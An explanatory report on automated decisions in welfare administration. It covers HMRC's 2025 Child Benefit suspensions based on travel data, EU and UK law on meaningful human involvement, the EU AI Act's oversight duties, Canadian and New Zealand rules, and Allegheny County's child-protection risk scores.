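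The 2025 data covered only flights, so a family that flew to Paris and came home by train through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned. Northern Ireland had a similar problem on a larger scale. A family might fly from Belfast to Spain, fly back to Dublin because the fare is cheaper, and drive north. British and Irish citizens can cross the land border freely, and the drive leaves no passenger record. The Home Office would have a record of the flight out of Belfast but not of the family's return.

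HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and confirmed 744 of them, or 90 per cent, as eligible, according to a September letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). The errors seem to have come from the routes people travelled rather than from anything about Northern Irish claimants. HMRC later found that Northern Irish claimants travelling to places other than Ireland broke the rules at rates comparable to claimants in the rest of the UK.

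Some ordinary return trips also looked one-way. Eve Craven took her son to New York for five days, and about 18 months later HMRC wrote that it had stopped his Child Benefit. The letter mentioned the trip and said there was no record of her return, as she told the BBC in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. Craven therefore knew why she had lost the money, unlike older Australians, who don't learn exactly why they were placed in their funding class. But she had to disprove a faulty record while HMRC withheld the money.

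### What changed between the pilot and the rollout

The Digital Economy Act, the two departments' legal basis for sharing the data, required a pilot, which HMRC ran from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before opening any enquiry, experienced compliance staff searched Pay As You Earn, the payroll tax system, for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This took judgement, because a payment might be a pension from a former employer or the salary of a company director who lived abroad. The check could not help the self-employed, who are not in the payroll system, but it removed 527 people before HMRC contacted them or stopped their money.

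At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials decided to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, where it could restore a payment but not prevent a suspension. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Ministers and HMRC described the change differently at first. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* says that HMRC "inadvertently omitted" the check, while Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, reports that Marks called the change streamlining. The National Audit Office describes a deliberate decision whose risks nobody formally assessed.

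The period the Home Office searched also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. It said it did not spot the change because the match rate had stayed about the same. A longer period should produce more matches, since it contains more trips whose return could be missing from the records. Because of the older records, some enquiries concerned children born after their parent's supposed absence, and some parents had to find tickets from years earlier. Craven's trip would probably have fallen outside the pilot's 12-month window.

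The third change was to the letter. Some people who move to Europe keep their right to Child Benefit under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's exit from the EU, and HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. It therefore sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to every flagged claimant who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), whatever their nationality. HMRC couldn't say how many people received this version, but believes most did. A British family back from a week in Spain might have had to answer dozens of questions about both parents' nationality, work and residence. HMRC had not tested the long form on anyone or asked its own customer-service specialists about it.

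A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, and in mid-2025 it recommended a wider rollout based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board about the new process because it regarded everything after the data transfer as its own responsibility. The rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, although the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major ones. The board therefore relied partly on the results of a safeguard that HMRC had already decided to move.

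HMRC also increased the number of enquiries before it could learn from the earliest cases. It opened between 200 and 450 a week in August and 1,438 in the week of 15 September, when many of the earliest claimants had only just reached their one-month deadline. By mid-October, rising call numbers had made it clear that something was wrong. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total, and stopped opening new ones only at the end of the month.

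### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries in the pilot and found 61 per cent of those claimants ineligible. The rate in its other Child Benefit enquiries was about 50 per cent, so it considered this a good result and took it as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 1,411 claimants, or 39 per cent, were eligible and lost their payments for a time. The pilot had therefore already shown that immediate suspension would stop payments to many eligible families, even after experienced staff had checked the payroll.

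By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 38 per cent of the claimants in the rollout as ineligible. This is not directly comparable with the pilot's 61 per cent, because only the pilot's figure excludes claimants whom the payroll check removed. The National Audit Office therefore counted all the matches that HMRC investigated in each stage. The last row of the table instead excludes the payroll cases from both stages.

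| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Ineligible, leaving out payroll removals | 61% | 49% |

On a like-for-like basis, the figure fell from 54 to 38 per cent. Both totals include the payroll cases, so moving the payroll check cannot explain the fall. HMRC attributes it to its decision in October to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also used a simpler payroll check in the rollout, which tended to favour the claimant. If these explanations are right, HMRC may have cleared some people in the rollout who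 had really left. But the strict process could have wrongly classed people as ineligible because they could not find the papers or never answered. The five-year search may also have brought in weaker matches. The published figures can't separate these effects.

According to Marks, HMRC had closed only about 1,000 cases as ineligible by December, but 9,600 by February, after a final four-week extension for people who had not been in touch. This rise suggests that many of the claimants ruled ineligible had never replied. Some will have stayed silent because they had emigrated, but others may have missed the letter or given up on the form. By late July the total had fallen to 9,300, or 39 per cent of closed cases, as people won reconsiderations.

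A very different figure had circulated in January. Sledge (2026) reported in *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* that HMRC had admitted wrongly accusing nearly three-quarters of the parents it investigated. Marks had told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, just under 72 per cent, were legitimate. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) describes the January figure as the share of payments HMRC had reinstated. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC corrected its numbers in March after further quality checks, classing 9,600 of about 23,800 claimants, or 40 per cent, as ineligible. The corrected series shows 13,100 claimants confirmed as eligible in January, about 4,000 fewer than Marks had told the committee.

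Any early count would also have overstated the share of eligible claimants, because HMRC cleared them first. By the end of December it had finished 93 per cent of the cases it eventually found eligible, but only 10 per cent of those it found ineligible. HMRC's own early assurance overstated the share of ineligible claimants. Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks* records that in November 2025 HMRC said, presumably on the basis of the pilot, that it was confident most of the suspensions were correct.

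### Whether a person decided

In a November 2025 letter, Marks assured the Treasury Committee that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement to Child Benefit" (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee*, 2025). That statement does not cover suspensions. Law Centre NI, which gives legal help in Northern Ireland, asked HMRC whether it had used automated decision-making to select the claimants whose payments it suspended.

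HMRC later told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the opening of enquiries, the suspensions or the final decisions. It said staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance and taking account of other circumstances, such as a claimant asking for more time. Such a request could hardly have affected the first suspension in 2025, because claimants learned of the enquiry from the letter that told them their money had stopped.

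The suspension and the final decision need separate tests. A member of staff acted before each payment stopped, which meets the first of the five conditions for a person who really decides. But without the payroll check, that person had little evidence except the match and a few administrative checks, which removed only 5 per cent of cases. Nobody could have distinguished Eve Craven from an emigrant with that information, so the second condition, evidence besides the machine's output, was not met. HMRC thought its temporary staff lacked the experience to interpret payroll records, so the condition about skill looks doubtful too. Whatever its legal status, the suspension was close to an automated decision in practice, because the official had no good basis for departing from the match.

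Staff used much more judgement in the final decision. They read the tickets, letters and statements claimants sent and could decide either way, so HMRC's statement about ending entitlement is fair for claimants who replied. For those who did not, staff had only the original match and the lack of a reply.

A family with one child goes without about £117 for each month of suspension. HMRC could not calculate how long payments took to resume on average, but its figures imply that around 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December, at least two months after their suspension. HMRC backdated the payments once it had confirmed eligibility, but families had to manage without the money until then. One critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* warned that even a short suspension could leave a poor household with missed rent,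 debt or a trip to a food bank. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63.

### Who had to prove what

HMRC had some reason to ask claimants for proof, because parents know where they live and have to show that they qualify when they first claim. In its equality assessment, HMRC predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for the eligible people the checks would catch, fewer than 1 per cent of recipients. It compared this with making every family reconfirm its claim from time to time. The exercise looks good against that alternative, since the rollout affected about 1 family in 290.

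The 14-page form was a bigger burden on claimants than predicted, and some of the proof was impossible to supply. A parent who had cancelled a holiday had no return ticket, and one who had driven home from Dublin had no boarding pass into the UK. Claimants also had to hand over bank statements and medical records, which some found intrusive. A false match therefore led HMRC to collect far more information about a family than the match had used.

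For 5,327 of the families, HMRC already had the evidence in its payroll system. It decided on 29 October to bring back the payroll check in a simpler form, trained the new staff to do it, and finished checking every open case on 14 November. It then restored these families' payments without asking them for anything. Bringing back the check and completing it took just over two weeks, so the original staffing problem was a weak reason for dropping the safeguard.

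HMRC resolved other cases by telephone. During the pilot, it had invited claimants to telephone interviews but stopped because few people attended. Calls worked much better once thousands of parents wanted their payments back, and HMRC handled over 22,500 of them between August 2025 and February 2026. On a call, claimants can explain things that the form has no box for, such as the drive from Dublin, although accepting someone's word also makes it easier to lie.

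### Savings and the price of asking first

The case for the data match itself is strong. HMRC found around 9,300 people in the rollout who had received money they were not entitled to, and its older methods would have missed many of them. It estimates gross savings of £60 million from these enquiries. Based on the pilot, it had projected £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3 from such work. The National Audit Office urged HMRC to keep trying new approaches.

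The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or four and a half years of payments for one child, so HMRC must be counting several years of payments per family. That is reasonable for a benefit that can run for 16 years without a review, but nobody can observe how long each family would have kept claiming. The figure also leaves out the cost of staff and of repairing the damage, which HMRC has not yet worked out.

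HMRC could have made most of these savings without stopping payments before claimants could answer. If it had given everyone a month to reply, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one month longer. At current rates, that would cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. These sums are 2 to 3 per cent of the estimated savings. HMRC could have tried to recover the money as an overpayment, though this is hard when people are abroad. The extra month would have given some 14,000 eligible families a chance to keep their payments running. HMRC said it suspended payments immediately because it did the same in similar small-scale exercises and the law gave it the discretion.

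### The redesign of March 2026

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 and changed the order of its steps. It now checks payroll and other tax records first, then gives the claimant a month to reply, and suspends the payment only if they don't. A claimant who misses that deadline has another month before HMRC makes a final decision.

| Step | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
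| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After the suspension | Before the enquiry |
| Payment stops | When the enquiry opens | When the enquiry opens | If the claimant has not replied within a month |
| First form | 14 questions | 73 questions for travellers to the EEA | Up to 15 questions |

HMRC also drops cases where a Northern Irish claimant left through Ireland or where the child was born after the absence. It asks for tickets and bank statements but no longer for letters from schools and doctors. People who were away for less than eight weeks, or who did not travel as planned, sign a declaration but must still send evidence that they live in the UK. At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week and had a separate team check how every case was handled.

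Under the new order of steps, the official sees some evidence besides the data match and the claimant can respond before any payments stop. The process also uses more travel data than before, because ferry and train records can show that someone came home. Self-employed parents still rely more on their own documents, and people who don't open their post can still lose the benefit.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Marks contrasts this with 39 per cent in the first rollout. Much of the improvement comes from a change in which cases are counted, because the payroll check now removes people before HMRC opens an enquiry. Without its payroll cases, the first rollout had a similar rate of 49 per cent. The new rate may still rise, since HMRC took longer to close ineligible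 cases than eligible ones in the first rollout. The clearer gain is that far fewer eligible families should lose money while HMRC checks their eligibility.

Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, had called the original rollout "cavalier", Dunton reports. In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said ministers were doing too little to assure the public that they were using data analytics appropriately to tackle fraud. It later opened an inquiry into the Child Benefit exercise and set a deadline of 3 July for evidence. In September Marks accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations, but told the Treasury Committee he expected the exercise to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024. HMRC and the Home Office are considering searching a longer period of travel history to make up part of the difference. Marks promised safeguards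 for people whose absence came before their claim, and steps to avoid investigating the same person twice. If the search period were extended, more parents would still have to prove that they came home from a trip they took years ago.

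## What European and UK law count as human involvement

When HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments in 2025, it maintained that staff had made each suspension by hand. That claim matters legally because public bodies in the EU and the UK take on extra duties when they let software decide without meaningful human involvement. Whether those duties apply depends on what regulators and courts accept as meaningful involvement.

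### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing Lena's income support would clearly have legal effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their finances, health or reliability. Lena's risk score is such a profile.

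Although the article describes a right, it works as a prohibition. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it. Benefits offices mostly need a law, because claimants have no contract with the state and can hardly refuse consent freely when they need the money. The regulation's introductory notes, which do not bind courts as the articles do, name the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as purposes that such a law may serve. They also say that these automated decisions should not concern a child, which is relevant to child-protection scores.

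A law that authorises automated decisions must also protect the people concerned. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Article 22 does not set this minimum for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide the same three rights. That law must also require sound statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and measures against discrimination. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

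These special rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If Lena's office refused claims by software alone, it would need a statute with safeguards and would have to give claimants meaningful information about the logic involved. If it paid one official to sign the refusals, and the regulator accepted that official's involvement as genuine, Article 22 would no longer apply, though the office would still have to keep its data accurate and treat people fairly. Hiring an official is much quicker than passing a statute. Once the official's role is just substantial enough to count, the office has no further reason under Article 22 to provide more time or better evidence.

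In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data-protection authorities, warned that organisations could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. It said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines do not bind courts and set no minimum time for a review.

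### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* dealt with another way around the rule, in which one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

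If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have got a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed it had made no decision, while the lender had made a decision but did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On this reasoning, the score still counts as an automated decision when a bank clerk handles the application afterwards, unless the clerk's own judgement has a real effect on the outcome.

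Connected public services often have the same structure. If the housing office closes nearly every application that the benefits office has flagged, the flag itself could count as a decision. The benefits office would then need a legal basis for the flag and would have to explain it. That would help Lena, because the housing clerk doesn't know why the benefits office flagged her.

The judgment does not settle how strongly the second organisation must rely on the score. The German court assumed strong reliance in its question, so the CJEU did not need to set a threshold. The case also does not deal directly with an office that both calculates the score and makes the decision. There, the question is whether the office's own official is meaningfully involved. A high rate of agreement with the score would not answer that question, as with the Spanish police officers who used VioGén.

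### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, rated her credit too weak. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

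Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed account of every step also fails, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the profile the company reported to the customer differed from the one it actually used, it must explain the one it used.

A good letter to Lena might read: "Your score was 81 because the register lists your brother at your address. Without his salary it would have been 58." She would then know what evidence to send. The script that Australian aged-care assessors use, which lists the kinds of information the algorithm takes into account, would fall well short. So would the algorithm's regression equations if the department published them without an explanation.

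A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically favour secrecy. The ruling is less helpful against a benefits office that keeps its rules secret for fear of fraud, because that is a different ground for refusal. The right to this kind of explanation also depends on the decision being automated under Article 22. An office may therefore owe Lena less of an explanation if it persuades a court that its official was genuinely involved than if it admits the software decided.

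### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. HMRC's suspensions in 2025 therefore fall under the old Article 22.

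The EU text leaves open what counts as human involvement, but Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Under this wording, a mere signature is not enough. The human must also be involved "in the taking" of the decision, so an appeal months later would not count.

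The bigger change is that an office making automated decisions with ordinary data no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data. As safeguards, Article 22C also requires it to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as calling this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

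| | EU Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with four safeguards, for ordinary data |
| Meaning of "solely" automated | The article gives no definition | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |
| What a benefits office usually needs | A law that authorises automation and protects claimants | A lawful basis for using the data, plus the safeguards |
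| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest laid down in law | Explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest |

The safeguards can all come after the decision, so if software stops Lena's advance tonight, Article 22C does not oblige the office to keep paying while she waits for a person to look at her case. Ministers could change this, because Article 22D lets them regulate how and when the safeguards must work. They can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. That power could give public bodies certainty, but a minister could also use it to make a superficial review count as meaningful.

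For sensitive data, the UK has kept something close to the old prohibition. If the office relies on explicit consent, the consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision. Otherwise the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A disability benefit usually depends on medical evidence, so automating it would need this stronger basis, while Lena's claim would not because it depends on wages and addresses. The stricter rule may be only a modest obstacle for government departments, which usually have a statute to rely on.

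### The regulator's draft criteria

The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO proposed an answer on 31 March 2026 in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the reviewer to:

- review the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
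- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person affected, and the organisation should record how. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count either. On that basis, Australia's aged-care funding classes would be automated decisions if the system operated in Britain, because the assessors only supply its data.

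These criteria cover the timing, authority and skill required by the five conditions for a person who really decides. They do not expressly require enough time for each case, evidence from outside the system, or protection for staff who disagree with it. In one of the ICO's own examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was wrong, even a long review of its data might not reveal the error.

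The draft also defines decisions narrowly, excluding systems that merely apply a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits agency might use this to argue that when software suspends everyone who misses a deadline, whoever wrote the rule made the decision. The draft clearly does cover software that profiles people to work out their entitlement, but many benefit rules fall between that and the payment card example. The European Data Protection Supervisor's broader definition is safer here because it would cover all of them.

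The ICO has some evidence that organisations misjudge their own systems. It worked with more than 30 employers on automated recruitment, and many described their tools as decision support. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The employers had volunteered, so the finding can't be used to estimate how often public bodies make the same mistake. But it suggests that an agency's description of its own tool deserves little weight without records of what reviewers did.

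The guidance was apparently not yet final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on the subject had not appeared either, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The draft is the best available indication of how the regulator will read the Act, but the wording may change and a court could disagree.

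### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, even one that only advises an official, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR imposes lighter duties when a person is involved. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act would probably not cover a program that applies a simple rule written entirely by people.

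Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under clause (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. Lena's caseworker, for example, would need to know that the population register can be months behind when people move house.

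Clause (b) requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and clause (c) requires that they can interpret the output correctly. A caseworker should know, for example, whether a score of 81 means an 81 per cent chance of an error or only that the claim looks riskier than 81 per cent of others.

Under clause (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under clause (e), the overseer must also be able to intervene or to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This wording suits factory machinery better than benefits software. If Lena's office switched off its software, the safe state would presumably mean that existing payments continued.

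Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, point out that a legal requirement to be aware of automation bias would be hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check that a warning appears on the screen, but not whether the caseworker keeps it in mind. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that sells a scoring tool, for example, has no control over the caseworker's workload.

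The office that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, does have that control. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the Act does not set a maximum caseload.

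Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. Someone harmed by a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when an official made the final decision, so a nominal reviewer would not deprive Lena of it.

Benefit claimants will have to wait for most of this protection. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July, reported that an amending law had postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so claimants probably cannot rely on it sooner. For high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin,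 the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

### Canada's impact levels and New Zealand's general power

Canada's federal government bases the level of human involvement on how much harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very serious effects that may be permanent. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Requirements for outside review and explanation also become stricter at higher levels.

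The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so adding a reviewer does not take a system out of its scope. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and its answers can determine whether anyone sees a case. If the department treats a stopped benefit as a short interruption that a later payment can correct, the system may be rated level II. If it takes into account that a family might lose its home in the meantime, level III seems more appropriate. Even at level III, the person who makes the "final decision" could still approve whatever the software recommends.

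New Zealand has instead given its benefits ministry, the Ministry of Social Development, a general power to automate decisions. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed under urgency on 29 May 2026, without select committee hearings or public submissions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. It became an Act on 4 June. Earlier law allowed only targeted uses of automation, according to the ministry's statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The Act lets the ministry approve software to make any decision under the provisions it specifies, with safeguards.

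The minister, Louise Upston, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that software would make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. Menéndez March (2026), in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, objected for the Green Party that the bill allowed every benefit decision to be automated. The minister was describing what the ministry planned to do, while Menéndez March was describing what the bill allowed, and a later government could change the plans without a new law. The Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned about how broad the power was.

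The ministry began using it on 1 July for two benefits paid to people who care for other people's children. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), software continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer misses the deadline. The ministry must normally give at least 20 working days' notice. In *Modernising our processes* (2026), Work and Income promises to tell clients when software made a decision and to have a person handle any request for a review. The ministry's internal standard requires substantial human involvement wherever it cannot sufficiently reduce unintended bias.

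Suspending payments to people who have not replied is correct only if the office knows who has replied, even though the decision seems to need no judgement. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that, under a separate review law passed in 2025, staff fell behind with the forms people had sent in and the ministry wrongly suspended some payments. The ministry repaid the money but could not say how many people had lost it or for how long. The 2026 Act did not cause those errors, but they show that even a very simple rule can go wrong when it depends on forms that staff have not yet processed.

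### An official with 200 cases a day

In a hypothetical benefits office, an official named Daniel receives 200 flagged claims a day. The software recommends suspending each one, but no claim is suspended until he presses "approve". In a seven-and-a-half-hour day without breaks, he has two minutes and 15 seconds for each claim, and he approves 196 of the recommendations. Neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum review time, so his caseload alone cannot determine whether his involvement is meaningful.

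It depends much more on what he has to check. If each flag means that a signed form is missing, Daniel can open the file, look for the form and stop the suspension if he finds it, so he would probably meet the ICO's draft criteria. If each flag is instead a risk score built from dozens of entries in five offices' records, he cannot consider those entries in two minutes, and he certainly has no time to ring an employer about one of them. The suspensions would then probably count as automated in the UK, even though he has full authority to reject them. The four claims he stopped would help the office's case only if its records showed that he had examined the others too.

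An EU regulator that followed the 2018 guidelines would probably reach the same conclusion. The SCHUFA judgment would provide a second argument for it if another body, such as the tax authority, had calculated the scores. Daniel's office follows the scores 98 per cent of the time, so a court could then treat the tax authority's scoring as the decision.

In the EU, the office would need a law that authorises automated suspensions and protects claimants. Without one, the suspensions would be unlawful even if every score was right. A UK office that used only ordinary data could continue if it had a lawful basis and offered the four safeguards. If the scores drew on health records, it would also need to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. From December 2027, an EU office would have a further reason to reduce Daniel's caseload, because the AI Act would require it to support him properly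 even if his involvement already counted as meaningful.

If Daniel reviewed 40 claims a day, he would have about 11 minutes for each, but the office would need five times as many officials. A UK office might do better to admit that the software decides and have Daniel answer the claimants who object. They would gain rights to information and human intervention that the office does not offer while it treats his click as a human decision. But they would still lose their money before anyone had listened to them unless the office also gave them time to reply before each suspension.

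## Risk scores staff could overrule: Allegheny County and Polish job centres

In 2016 and 2017, child-protection hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, chose not to investigate about a third of the reports that their software had marked for mandatory investigation. Clerks in Polish job centres reportedly changed the software's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Both groups had the authority to overrule their software, which Australia's aged-care assessors have lost, so authority alone cannot explain the difference.

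### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which child-protection reports to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so staff have discretion mainly over reports of neglect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that before the tool, call screeners could look up everyone named in a report in a data warehouse that links child-protection records with those of the courts, the jail and other county services. But they had little guidance on how to use these records and never learned what became of the families, so they had little chance to improve.

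The tool condenses the records into one number. In its first version, one statistical model estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated, and a second estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. The models drew on past reports, criminal history, behavioural health treatment and use of public assistance. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of the cases used to build the model. The screener saw only the highest score of any child in the household, with no explanation.

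Showing the highest score in each household makes large families more likely to get a high score. The top three steps, 18 and above, should contain about 15 per cent of scores, but more than a quarter of children were in households with a removal score in that range, partly because one child's high score applies to all the siblings.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps staff followed. A caseworker took the call, gathered information, assessed the danger to the children, recommended whether to investigate, and only then ran the tool. A supervisor read the report with the score and made the final decision. Staff could freely overrule the score for most reports. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation as mandatory, and only a supervisor could overrule it, giving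 written reasons.

In later versions, this "high-risk protocol" replaces the number with a notice. A matching low-risk protocol recommends no investigation for low-scoring households without young children, but staff can overrule it without a supervisor's approval. The burden of justification therefore falls on staff who decide not to investigate a high-scoring family. Staff who visit families after the screening never see the score.

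### A fault that displayed wrong scores

For much of the tool's first year and a half, a fault made some database queries return zeros for families that did have records, so a mother with several earlier child-protection cases could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and the correct scores could be recalculated. Researchers could not ethically have shown screeners false scores on purpose, but the fault had already done so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the difference between the faulty and correct scores to find out whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

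The study compared decisions made between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with later decisions up to December 2017. It covered 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports in both periods, probably because the number of investigators limited how many it could take on. But the tool changed which families the county investigated. Among reports whose corrected score made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

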